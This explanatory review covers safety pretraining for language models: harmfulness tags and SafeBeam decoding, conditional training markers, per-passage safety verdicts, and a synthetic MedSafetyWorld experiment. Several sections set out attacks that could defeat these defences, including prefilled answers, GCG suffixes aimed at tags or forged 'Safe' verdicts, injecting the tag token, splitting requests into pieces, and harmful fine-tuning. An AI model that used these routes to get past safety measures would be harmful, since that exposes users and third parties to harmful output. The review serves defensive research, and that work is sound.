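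The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. Adding reflections from the start of pretraining lowered the average attack success rate on five sets of attacks to 1.7%, a 63% reduction from the ordinary model. Removing documents that SafeLM's classifier scored 3 or higher had no clear benefit. The researchers found no significant effect on general ability.

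The improvement is smaller than the percentage suggests, because the ordinary model's rate was already only about 4.6%. The ordinary model never complied on one of the five sets, which uses persuasion. After readers of the project's forum post questioned whether some of the differences were statistically significant, Minder and colleagues added error bars, some of which overlapped. They agreed that the tests had become too easy to distinguish the models well, and released a fuller paper with larger models in August 2026.

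Minder and colleagues also left sections out of the charter, which comes closer than an attack success rate to testing whether a model has learned reasons. A model that had learned general principles should apply some of them to the missing subjects. They describe the model's adherence to the assistant's character as somewhat brittle, though they are unsure how best to measure it. They guess that when the model does not adopt the character, it falls back on behaviour it learned from the rest of its pretraining text.

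## Harmfulness tags and decoding that avoids them

Unlike a moral reflection, a harmfulness tag marks a text as harmful without explaining why. The tag is useful because it is easy to measure. As the model writes, SafeBeam can measure the probability that the tag comes next and steer the answer away from text where the tag is likely. Both the tag and SafeBeam build on earlier work that labelled bad text instead of removing it.

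### Good and bad markers

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues looked for a way for a model to learn from offensive text without imitating it. Conditional training worked best of the methods they tried. They split each document into sentences and used Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, to estimate the probability that each sentence was toxic. They then put a marker before each sentence, "good" if the probability was below a strict threshold of about 0.06% and "bad" if it was above.

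Earlier forms of conditional training put one marker before a whole document, but Korbak and colleagues found that marking each sentence worked substantially better. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, also from 2023, describes a coarser method that adds a toxicity score to each 2,000-token stretch, either as a raw number or as an instruction in plain language.

The model trains on the markers as well as the text. If *m* is a marker and *x* is the sentence after it, training maximises their joint log-probability, which is a sum of two terms:

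log P(m, x | earlier text) = log P(m | earlier text) + log P(x | m, earlier text)

The term log P(x | m, earlier text) trains the model to write sentences that fit their markers. To get inoffensive text, the researchers start generation with the "good" marker, then block the model from producing either marker. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the model as learning to imitate internet text "conditioned on alignment scores".

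The term log P(m | earlier text) trains the model to predict the marker. Conditional training does not use this prediction when the model generates text, but SafeBeam depends on a similar one.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text SafeLM trained on. They scored 4,096 samples from each model with Detoxify. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for one with conditional training. The same classifier had labelled the training text, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Detoxify scores as toxic. Discarding the worst documents also worked well, but on two other tasks, keeping personal information out of text and writing tidy Python code, it reduced general ability more than any other method.

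Conditional training also made it harder to get offensive text from the model deliberately. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote openings meant to draw out such text, using the openings that had worked best as examples for the next round. The most effective one produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, compared with 0.16 from the model with conditional training. Scores were still rising after the tenth round, so a longer attack could probably have raised them further.

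Google has used related methods in much larger models but has published little about them. According to *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open pretraining corpus, Google's report on its 2023 model PaLM 2 mentions control tokens as a way to address toxicity but gives too little detail to reproduce the method. Korbak and colleagues write that Google added control tokens to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, with good results for toxicity.

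Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures, along with dataset filtering and fine-tuning. The card does not define the term, mention control tokens or estimate how much the measure helped. It says the model is less vulnerable to jailbreaks than the previous model, but calls this vulnerability "still an open research problem".

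### SafeLM's tag

SafeLM uses one marker instead of two, a token that reads "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues insert it at random positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. The number of tags is 5% of the passage's length, so a harmful passage of 1,000 tokens gets about 50. Sam and colleagues describe the same step as a 5% chance of a tag at each position, which would make the number vary, usually between about 36 and 64 for a passage of this length.

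A tag can appear anywhere, even mid-sentence. A page on how to spy on a partner might read "wait until he has [tag] fallen asleep". Unlike contextual rewriting, tagging leaves the harmful words in place, so the model still learns to write them. The model learns to predict the tags in the same way as any other token.

Because the positions are random, the model cannot work out exactly where the next tag will be. The best it can do is match the tag's frequency, which is about 5% in harmful passages and zero in safe ones. When the model is unsure which kind of passage it is reading, the best prediction lies in between:

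P(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × P(passage is harmful | text so far)

If the text so far suggests a 60% chance that the passage is harmful, the tag should have a probability of about 3%. The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of harm, on a scale from 0 to 5%.

This estimate has two weaknesses, both caused by how the tags are placed. The first is that the model can often predict tags without using the content. Safe text never contains tags, so once a passage has one, more are predictable. About 95% of harmful passages will have a tag within the first 60 tokens, and only the text before that tag requires the model to recognise harm from the words alone. The model has to do the same when it writes an answer, because the answer contains no tags.

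The other weakness is that the model can treat a long stretch without tags as evidence of safety. Suppose that, judging by its words alone, an answer has a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. A harmful passage in the training text has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of running for 100 tokens without a tag, so a model that had learned this pattern perfectly would multiply the odds by 0.006 after 100 untagged tokens. Its estimate of harm would fall from 90% to about 5%, and the tag's probability from 4.5% to about 0.25%, even though the words were just as harmful.

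SafeLM may not have learned the pattern this well. Measuring the tag's probability at different points in long harmful answers would show whether it has. Li and colleagues put a written verdict after each passage instead of using scattered tags.

The tagged examples in SafeLM's post-training data are answers from WildGuardMix, and Maini and colleagues put their share at 10%.

There is some evidence that tags change how a model represents harm. Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe web text using only a model's activations at the last token. They used 500 examples of each kind and repeated the test with five random seeds. The classifier separated the two kinds most cleanly in models trained on tags from the start of pretraining.

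Much of this result may follow from the training task. The classifier used activations from the final layer, which the model uses to compute its next-token probabilities. A model that gives the tag a higher probability in harmful text must represent the difference in that layer. Activations from the first and middle layers showed a similar but weaker pattern, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to the last step.

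### How SafeBeam works

A language model usually generates text by picking each token at random from the most likely options. Beam search instead extends several partial answers, called beams, at the same time. It ranks beams by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities, which is never positive and is closer to zero for more likely text. Ordinary beam search keeps the *k* most likely beams after each step.

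SafeBeam adds a check on the tag. For each new token, it does the following:

1. Extend every beam with each of its *N* likeliest next tokens. Each result is a candidate.
2. Add the new token's log-probability to the beam's total.
3. Run the model on each candidate and read the probability that the tag comes next.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
5. Keep the *k* likeliest of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

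When the answer is complete, SafeBeam returns the beam with the highest total. The tag does not have to appear, because the program only reads its probability.

Here is one step with *k* = 2 and six candidates. The numbers are invented, and some tag probabilities are well above 5% to make the differences easy to see. Only their order affects the result.

| Candidate | Log-probability | Tag probability | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
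|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.30 | Keeps | Discards because of the tag |
| B | −1.2 | 0.02 | Keeps | Keeps |
| C | −1.5 | 0.20 | Drops | Discards because of the tag |
| D | −1.9 | 0.03 | Drops | Keeps |
| E | −2.4 | 0.01 | Drops | Drops as less likely |
| F | −2.6 | 0.12 | Drops | Discards because of the tag |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B, the two most likely candidates. SafeBeam first discards A, C and F, the half with the highest tag probabilities. Of the remaining candidates, it keeps B and D because they are more likely than E. E has the lowest tag probability, but SafeBeam uses tag probabilities only in the first step.

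The check makes the text less natural. It replaces A with D, which is only about 41% as probable (e⁻⁰·⁹), and a similar drop in probability can occur at every token.

SafeBeam and conditional training use the same relationship from opposite directions. By Bayes' rule:

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) ÷ P(good)

Generating text after a "good" marker raises the probability of text that would probably have earned that marker. SafeBeam uses the text's ordinary probability and applies a separate judgement about harm. It discards the worse half of the candidates, including any that only just fall in that half, however likely they are.

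### Why SafeBeam might resist attacks

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still recognised harm but no longer connected it with refusing. SafeBeam could help because it makes this connection a rule in the decoding program, where fine-tuning cannot change it. If the model still gives harmful text a higher tag probability, SafeBeam can act on the difference even when the model no longer refuses.

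Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain no tags, might still lower the tag's probability everywhere. That alone would not matter much, because SafeBeam only compares candidates with one another, but SafeBeam would fail if fine-tuning changed their order. Similarly, the tag's probability could fall as an answer grows longer without changing the ranking, because all the candidates at a given step have the same length.

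SafeBeam also works at every token, whereas ordinary refusal training mainly affects the opening words. If an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer, SafeBeam can still favour continuations that turn away from it. But it can only choose among the continuations the model generates, and there may be no safe one if the model has never learned to turn away from a harmful answer midway.

An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could also target the tag. The GCG attack that Sam and colleagues used searches only for a suffix that makes the opening word "Sure" more likely, but an attacker could search for one that also lowers the tag's probability in harmful answers. SafeBeam's resistance to the ordinary attack therefore does not show that it would resist one designed against it.

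A user can also attack a model that runs without SafeBeam by typing the tag into a request. The tag appeared in the training data only among harmful words, so including it might make a harmful continuation more likely. A company can remove the tag from users' messages, much as Korbak and colleagues block their markers during generation.

### Always discarding half

SafeBeam discards half of the candidates even when none of them is dangerous. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and every candidate has a tag probability close to zero. SafeBeam still ranks them and drops half, based on meaningless differences. If it drops "Paris", the model has to continue with a worse candidate, unless a good answer survives in another beam.

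The opposite case, in which all six candidates are harmful, is more dangerous. If their tag probabilities are between 0.30 and 0.35, SafeBeam still keeps some of them. The rule guarantees only that an answer is safer than some alternatives, so the answer may still be unsafe.

As a partial remedy, Sam and colleagues also stop generation if the model produces the tag, and a service can then show a standard refusal instead. Another option would be to set a fixed limit on the tag's probability, keep only the candidates below it, and refuse if none remain. This would let harmless answers through and stop clearly harmful ones, but it would work badly if the tag's probability fell during a long answer, which is one reason to rank candidates instead.

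The check also needs extra computation. Maini and colleagues call looking one token ahead "lightweight", but the amount of computation depends on the number of candidates. With 10 beams and 10 continuations for each, SafeBeam has to evaluate 100 candidates for every new token, while ordinary beam search needs 10 evaluations and sampling a single answer needs one. For a 256-token answer, SafeBeam needs 25,600 evaluations and sampling needs 256. Many evaluations can run at once, so the delay would be much smaller than this difference suggests, but they still take up hardware that could serve other users.

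Beam search also makes it harder to show an answer while the model is writing it, because a beam that scores lower at one point can later score highest.

SafeBeam works only where the developer controls decoding. A company can apply it even to models that customers have fine-tuned through its service. Without SafeBeam, as in a downloaded copy of SafeLM, the tags protect only to the extent that training on them changed the model.

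### What the comparisons leave open

Part of SafeBeam's benefit may come from beam search itself. Sam and colleagues compare SafeBeam, run with 10 beams, with random sampling from the ten most likely next tokens, stopping both after 256 tokens. Unlike random sampling, SafeBeam both searches for a likely answer and avoids the tag. After safety post-training, the most likely answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which random sampling will sometimes miss. Testing ordinary beam search with 10 beams would show how much the tag adds.

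SafeBeam also gives the same answer every time, so Sam and colleagues report a single result for each model. A second model trained in the same way might still give different answers.

Starting the safety measures early may also increase over-refusal, depending on the decoding method. It did not do so with random sampling. With SafeBeam, models that trained on the measures from the start refused slightly more harmless requests than models that started them later, but more of the answers they did give were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that earlier training ties the tag more closely to real harm, so SafeBeam filters more precisely. This explains the better answers but fits less well with the extra refusals, since a more precise filter should also refuse fewer harmless requests.

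### How many tags, and when

Maini and colleagues tried tagging rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, each combined with the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and moral-education text. The attack success rate was lowest at 5%, which they describe as a balance between too weak a signal and too many tags. They do not report the attack success rates, so it is unclear how much better 5% was.

There are good reasons to expect a middle rate to work best. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, rates of 3%, 5% and 10% give about 30, 50 and 100 tags. A low rate gives the model fewer chances to learn what the tags mean, but a high rate breaks up the text more. The first tag also comes sooner at a high rate, after about 10 tokens on average at 10% compared with about 33 at 3%, so the model has less untagged text from which to learn to recognise harm by its words. Korbak and colleagues put their markers at the start of each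 sentence, which leaves the sentences intact. Testing that placement in SafeLM would show whether random positions are an advantage.

Maini and colleagues also compared using tags in pretraining with adding them only in post-training. After the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with tags in pretraining and about 30% of the time with tags only in post-training. They conclude that a model has to learn the association early, because an association learned in post-training breaks too easily.

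The 22-point gap probably overstates the effect of timing. The model tagged in post-training had gone through standard pretraining. The model tagged in pretraining had a result of about 8%, which matches that of the full SafeLM recipe, so it had probably also trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral-education text. Those measures alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

If so, the fairer comparison is between each model and the same model without tags. Tags in pretraining would have lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, a 60% reduction. Tags in post-training would have lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%, a 23% reduction. Tags in pretraining still do better in relative terms, but the two reductions are much closer in percentage points, at about 12 and 9.

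Decoding could explain some of the remaining difference. Maini and colleagues do not state which decoding method they used in this comparison. If the model with early tags used SafeBeam, its result reflects both the tags and the search. A cleaner test would pretrain two models on the same text, tag the harmful passages for only one, tag the post-training data for both, and decode all the answers the same way.

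Korbak and colleagues ran a test closer to this one, although with much smaller models and a different goal. They kept the training text and its order the same and varied when the markers began. On the task of avoiding personal information, the score for unwanted content (lower is better) was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. The gap was wider when the markers began in the last tenth. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because for the late starts they also restarted the learning-rate schedule and tuned some training settings separately.

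One cause may be that a new token takes time to learn. When Korbak and colleagues added their markers to models already trained without them, the models' general ability and behaviour both got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. If a tag first appears in post-training, and only in a small share of the examples, the model may not get enough training on it to recover from such a drop.

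## Safety verdicts written after each passage

SafeLM places its harmfulness tag at random, so a tag can come before the harm it marks. Li and colleagues object that such a tag does not teach a model to judge what it has just read. They also argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour from entirely safe text. They instead propose Safety Reflection Pretraining, which adds a short written verdict after every passage in pretraining and post-training.

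### From passage to verdict

Li and colleagues split each document into sentences and join neighbouring sentences into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" and gives a category of harm for the unsafe ones. The label goes directly after the passage, between two markers that separate it from the text. An "Unsafe" label is followed by one more marker, which signals a model to stop writing.

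A page about phones might look like this, with the special markers written out in words:

> Most phones lock after a minute or two without use. A short delay keeps other people from reading messages on an unattended phone.
>
> [Verdict: Safe]
>
> To read a partner's messages in secret, wait until he has fallen asleep and then pick up his phone.
>
> [Verdict: Unsafe, privacy] [End of text]

The rest of the page still follows in the training text, because the researchers put all the passages back in their original order. Later, if the model is writing an answer and labels its own last passage unsafe, it will probably produce the stop marker next, which ends the answer.

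Korbak and colleagues' conditional training puts a marker before the sentence it describes. Here the order is the other way round. For a passage *x* and its verdict *v*, training maximises:

log P(x, v | earlier text) = log P(x | earlier text) + log P(v | x, earlier text)

The first term trains the model to write the passage, even if it is harmful. The second trains it to judge the passage after reading all of it. SafeLM's tag is a weaker signal because its probability is only about 5% even in plainly harmful text. The probability of an "Unsafe" verdict can range from 0 to 100%, so the verdict can stop an answer under ordinary decoding, without a method like SafeBeam.

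In post-training, each example answer starts with a verdict on the user's request and has another verdict after every passage. Some examples begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal, as in the training that Qi and colleagues proposed.

In one of the paper's examples, a verdict stopped an attack. The attacker asked for instructions and tools for breaking into a car without being traced, and wrote the first few characters of the answer. The model continued with a muddled sentence about a wedge and small plastic parts, then wrote "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts" and stopped.

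The verdict that the text was unsafe came after the text itself. This did no harm here because the text was useless, but a more capable model could fit a working instruction into 100 words. A company could withhold each passage until its verdict is written, which would slightly delay the answer.

The verdicts also depend on the classifier. On a combination of four public tests, Qwen3Guard recognised 91.3% of unsafe answers and 96.4% of safe ones, compared with 70.2% and 87.5% for one of SafeLM's embedding classifiers. However, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about 37% of users' safe requests. Labelling 100 billion tokens takes about 3,200 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips.

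### A made-up world of compounds and outcomes

Nobody can check all the web text a model was trained on, so it is hard to show that a model learned something harmful from safe text alone. Li and colleagues therefore invented a small world, MedSafetyWorld, and trained models on nothing else. It has 10,000 fictional compounds with medical-sounding names, 1,500 outcomes, and a list of which compounds cause which outcomes, alone or in pairs. For example, glynervoxil causes acute appetite loss, and normorainol causes enhanced decision accuracy.

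A text can go forward, from a compound to its outcome, or in reverse, from an outcome to a compound that causes it. Only one of the four combinations counts as harmful:

| Direction | Safe outcome | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: what does this compound do? | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reverse: what causes this outcome? | Allowed | Forbidden |

The reasoning is that patients need to know about side effects, while someone who asks which compound causes a given harm may want to hurt somebody. The rule is crude, since it also forbids a doctor from asking what could have caused a patient's chills.

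The researchers used up to 1,400 templates to turn each fact into many sentences, and trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens. Post-training then taught the models to answer allowed questions and refuse forbidden ones. All the models refused forbidden questions when asked directly, so the researchers tried two attacks. In the first, they began the model's answer with either "the" or a "Safe" verdict and reported whichever worked better. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless examples. An attack succeeded if the model named a compound that really causes the harmful outcome.

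The experiment compared five versions of the pretraining text. The ordinary version contained all four kinds of text, including the forbidden kind. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the other four, which were meant to make the model safer.

| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering: forbidden text deleted | 30.60% | 43.20% |
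| Rewriting: forbidden text reworded to call the outcome dangerous | 43.00% | 62.00% |
| Strict filtering: all text about harmful outcomes deleted | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Verdicts: forbidden text deleted and verdicts added | 7.60% | 2.20% |

Strict filtering was the safest, but accuracy on allowed questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. With verdicts, accuracy was 75.00%.

The result for ordinary filtering is the main evidence that safe data is not enough. The model trained on filtered data had never read a forbidden text, but under attack it gave a correct forbidden answer almost a third of the time. Guessing does not explain this, because on average only about 13 of the 10,000 compounds cause a given outcome on their own, so a compound picked at random would be right about 0.13% of the time.

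### Working out the forbidden answer

The filtered text still contains the facts needed for a forbidden answer. An allowed forward text states that glynervoxil causes appetite loss, and allowed reverse texts about safe outcomes show the model how to go from an outcome to a compound. A model that combines the two can name glynervoxil when someone asks how to cause appetite loss. Similarly, a leaflet that warns against mixing a sleeping pill with alcohol is useful to most readers, but also to someone who wants to drug a stranger.

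But language models are usually bad at this kind of reversal. A model that has learned "A causes B" often cannot name A when given B, a failure known as the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward facts leaves the model with no preference for the right answer to the reversed question. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested several training methods on four sets of reversal problems in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) and found that a model can recall a fact in reverse only if training makes it predict the item that the fact starts from. A forward text about glynervoxil doesn't do this, because the compound comes first and the model predicts the outcome.

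Reversed examples about other facts may help, but MedSafetyWorld's pretraining text may also contain reversed examples of the same facts. It includes a third kind of sentence, which mentions a compound and its outcome together in different wording. If some of these sentences put a harmful outcome before its compound, the model was trained to predict the compound from the outcome. This would fit *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), which reports that training on both orders largely removes reversal failures.

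In that case the filtered text nearly stated the forbidden answers, so the model had to infer less than Li and colleagues suggest. They could check this by removing those sentences for harmful outcomes and repeating the attacks.

The result for rewriting is less surprising, because the rewritten texts call the outcome dangerous but still link it to the compound. The model therefore learned the forbidden answers along with a warning. The experiment shows that a warning does not stop a model from using a fact, which matters for pages with dangerous technical details. It shows less about SafeLM's rewriting of hateful or cruel pages, which aims to change the attitude a model learns rather than hide a fact.

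The fall in accuracy under strict filtering could come entirely from the allowed questions about harmful side effects, since the strictly filtered model was trained on no text about them. If the three kinds of allowed question count equally, a model that got every side-effect question wrong and did as well as before on the others would score about 49%. The actual score of 53.89% therefore doesn't imply that the model got worse at the other two kinds. Losing all ability to answer questions about side effects is still a serious flaw in a medical model.

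The MedSafetyWorld results therefore match earlier research on filtering more closely than they first seem to. Removing a whole subject worked, as it did for weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance*, but removing one direction of a question while keeping the facts did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

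### Verdicts in models trained on web text

Li and colleagues also tested two of their 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on web text with verdicts and the other on web text without them. Before any post-training, the model with verdicts continued 2.92% of harmful text openings harmfully, compared with 9.89% for the model without them. After post-training, both models refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

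For the prefilling attack, the researchers gave each model the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests. The ordinary model complied 64.24% of the time. The model trained with safety verdicts did better on this attack and on both sets of GCG attacks.

A variant with a short hint after each verdict, describing what the next passage should be about, complied with 0.30% of the prefilled requests. Its rates on the GCG attacks were about 1% or lower, while the ordinary model's were 21.19% and 35.70%. These figures may slightly overstate the variant's safety, because they also appear in an earlier version of the paper, in which an attack counted as a failure whenever the answer contained an "Unsafe" verdict, even if harmful text came first.

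The spacing of the verdicts matters too. Li and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models on 25 billion tokens, with different maximum passage lengths. The table shows how often each model complied under attack.

| Maximum words per passage | Prefilling | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.21% | 4.44% | 0.67% |
| 200 | 26.96% | 29.77% | 22.00% |
| 300 | 39.39% | 24.22% | 30.67% |
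| 1,000 | 33.03% | 6.44% | 23.78% |

Passages of 100 words gave the best result on every attack. Li and colleagues think that frequent verdicts keep the model constantly aware of safety, but beyond 100 words there is no steady trend, and 1,000-word passages did better than 300-word ones on all three attacks. Answer length could also explain the result. If most answers have fewer than 200 words, only 100-word passages reliably put a verdict partway through, where it can stop the model before it finishes the answer.

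*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds an assistant's moral reflections to web pages at random points in the text. It reports that moving them to the end made models only marginally easier to attack, though the models followed the project's written principles less well. This result may not apply to short verdicts after each passage, because a reflection also gives reasons and each document has only one.

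### Teaching verdicts only in post-training

A developer could teach the verdict format in post-training alone, without labelling a pretraining corpus. Li and colleagues trained a model this way and compared how well it and the model pretrained with verdicts judged answers written by a third model, Qwen2-72B. To get unsafe answers from this large base model, they rewrote requests from public safety tests as the openings of texts for it to complete.

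| Measure | Verdicts only in post-training | Verdicts in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (unsafe answers that the model flags) | 80.35% | 91.22% |
| Precision (flagged answers that are unsafe) | 97.75% | 94.89% |
| F1 | 88.20% | 93.02% |

For every 1,000 unsafe answers, the model with verdicts in both stages would miss about 88 and the other model about 197. The first model would also raise more false alarms, about 49 compared with 18, and a false alarm can cut off a harmless answer. Its recall is almost the same as the classifier's 91.3%, so better labels may be the easiest way to raise recall further.

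A model under attack can fail by calling unsafe text safe or by no longer writing verdicts. The model that learned verdicts only in post-training failed more often in both ways than the one that learned them in both pretraining and post-training, and wrong judgements were the more common problem. Both models held up well after benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon removed the verdicts learned only in post-training, while those learned in both stages lasted longer.

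MedSafetyWorld gave a larger gap for benign fine-tuning. Adding verdicts to pretraining lowered the attack success rate from 33.00% to 2.20% when the fine-tuning data included a few examples with verdicts. When all the fine-tuning data had verdicts, the rate fell from 6.40% to zero.

Adding verdicts only in pretraining did almost nothing to stop attacks on the finished model. If the example answers in post-training contain no verdicts, the model learns to answer without them. A developer who adopts the method therefore has to use it in both stages, and anyone who later trains the model has to keep the format.

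The researchers repeated the comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. At every size, the model with verdicts in both stages had the lowest attack success rate and judged text most accurately. But among models with verdicts only in post-training, accuracy in judging text rose quickly with size. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn the difference between safe and unsafe text, so labelling a whole pretraining corpus might bring little benefit in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that adding verdicts only to a later part of pretraining may be enough for larger models.

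### Attacks aimed at the verdicts

Only one of the attacks described above targets the verdicts directly, so the results for the others may make the defence look stronger than it is. In MedSafetyWorld, the researchers sometimes began the model's answer with a "Safe" verdict, as if the model had already judged the request safe. The ASR of 7.60% is the higher of the results for this opening and for the opening "the", so the defence held up fairly well, though in a tiny model and with a very simple definition of harm.

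In the tests of the larger models, the prefilled text was only the first 20 characters of an ordinary harmful answer, with no forged verdicts. An attacker who can write the start of an answer could write several harmful passages and put a "Safe" verdict after each one. With these apparent approvals in its context, the model might label the next harmful passage "Safe" as well. A company could prevent this by removing verdict markers from any text a customer supplies.

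GCG is harder to block because the attacker changes only the request. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with "Sure, here is", but a model that writes verdicts normally begins by judging the request. The suffix therefore has to suppress the verdict as well as the refusal, which Li and colleagues conclude is difficult for GCG. An attacker who knew the format could instead search for a suffix that makes the model write "Safe" and then comply. The paper describes no such attack, so its low GCG figures show only that the verdicts resist attackers who don't know about them.

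Someone could also ask for harmful help in pieces. The classifier labels one passage at a time, so instructions spread over several innocent-looking passages might get a "Safe" verdict after each. The model can take earlier passages into account, but its training labels do little to teach it to. Li and colleagues see the same weakness in filtered data, where harmless facts add up to a harmful answer.

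### When the provider loses control

The results after fine-tuning depend on two steps taken by the company that runs the model. For every model in the comparison, the company mixes about 30 post-training examples into the customer's data. For the model trained on verdicts, it also begins every answer with the marker that opens a verdict, so that the model has to judge the request before doing anything else.

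With this help, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The ordinary model and SafeLM each complied with more than 75% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples. The comparison somewhat favours the verdicts, because the other models had no similar help at the start of their answers.

Without either kind of help, the attack success rate of the model with verdicts rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it without this help, so the method gives open models little protection against a determined attacker.

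Li and colleagues hoped that the variant with hints would last longer, because a hint helps the model predict the next passage and training should therefore favor its continued use. But after fine-tuning on school mathematics data without verdicts, this variant's ASR still rose from 0% to 33.5%.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives another reason to ask how much of the protection comes from the mixed-in examples. After finished models were trained on 60,000 examples from chemistry teaching material, their compliance with direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the models' earlier safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including the one with ordinary pretraining. When the fine-tuning data is harmless, repeating some safety examples may therefore work just as well without any change to pretraining.

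After harmful fine-tuning, however, Li and colleagues' ordinary model still complied most of the time, even though it also had its 30 examples. To find out how much the verdicts and the marker that forces a verdict each contribute in this case, they would have to remove each one separately.

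## When in pretraining the measures should begin

SafeLM's developers applied their safety measures from the start of pretraining. A later start would be more convenient, because a developer could try several versions of the measures on one partly trained model without repeating the whole run. Sam and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects safety.

### Four starting points

The team pretrained models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens each. It trained each model on safe text alone up to a set point, then on text that included the measures.

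| Start of the measures | Safe text alone | Text with the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens |
| 100% (never) | 600 billion tokens | None |

The experiment was run once with all the measures and once without the harmfulness tags. Each pretraining run took six to seven days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. For ordinary sampling, the error ranges cover only variation between sampled answers, not between pretraining runs.

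Unlike an ordinary model, the model that never got the measures trained only on safe text. Maini and colleagues found that such a model was easier to attack than one trained on unfiltered text. The gap between this model and the others therefore probably overstates what the measures add to ordinary pretraining.

### The safest start depends on the decoding method

The researchers tested each model at the same three stages as SafeLM and also attacked it with GCG's automatically optimised suffixes. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate with ordinary random sampling and with SafeBeam, the decoding method that avoids the harmfulness tag.

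| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model that never got the measures was the least safe. Starting the measures 60% of the way through pretraining worked well at first, but after fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that started at 0% or 20% did better. This is the study's clearest result, and it matters because fine-tuning is usually what weakens a model's refusals.

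In experiments by Sam and colleagues, starting early worked better than starting very late or never, and they summarise their results as favouring an earlier start. With ordinary sampling, however, the best start was usually not the earliest one. Someone who downloads an open model will probably use ordinary sampling, so a developer of open models has more reason to start 20% of the way through pretraining than at the beginning.

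Under the GCG attack, SafeBeam worked much better in the models that started the measures 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining than in the model that trained on tags from the start. The researchers call this surprising. SafeBeam relies on the tag, and the model that started earliest had the most practice with it.

Each model's suffix came from a separate 500-step search, so some of the gap may come from luck in the search. Repeating the search several times per model would show how much.

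### General ability and over-refusal

Starting the measures early did not make the models less capable. Average scores on standard tests, including science questions, factual recall and school mathematics, were 37.2% when the measures began at the start of pretraining, 36.7% when they began 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% for the model that never got them. In other research, repeated training runs differed by up to about half a point, so the gap between 0% and 20% could easily be chance. The 1.6-point gap between 0% and 60% is less likely to be chance, although the other research used different tests.

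Sam and colleagues tested over-refusal with harmless requests from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. With ordinary sampling, models whose safety measures began at 0% or 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often than the others. They think this is because the synthetic safety text is well written and easy to learn from. Refusals rose slightly with an earlier start only when SafeBeam was used.

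Most Alpaca requests don't sound dangerous, so the results give little evidence about whether starting the measures early makes a model refuse harmless questions that do, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

### A straight boundary between safe and harmful text

The classifier that Sam and colleagues used to look for signs of harm in the models' activations was a linear probe. If *h* is the list of activations at the last token of a text, the probe computes:

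score = w · h + b

The weights *w* and the constant *b* define a flat boundary between the texts the probe classifies as unsafe and those it classifies as safe.

The researchers measured the separation as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the final layer of the base models, the AUC ranged from roughly 0.785 to 0.815 and was highest for the model trained with tags from the start. Without tags, starting the measures earlier raised the AUC only a little.

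The range is narrow, since a probe with an AUC of 0.815 ranks about 815 out of 1,000 pairs of texts correctly and one with 0.785 ranks about 785. Instruction tuning left the final-layer values about the same, at roughly 0.79 to 0.825. Middle-layer values were much lower, at around 0.7.

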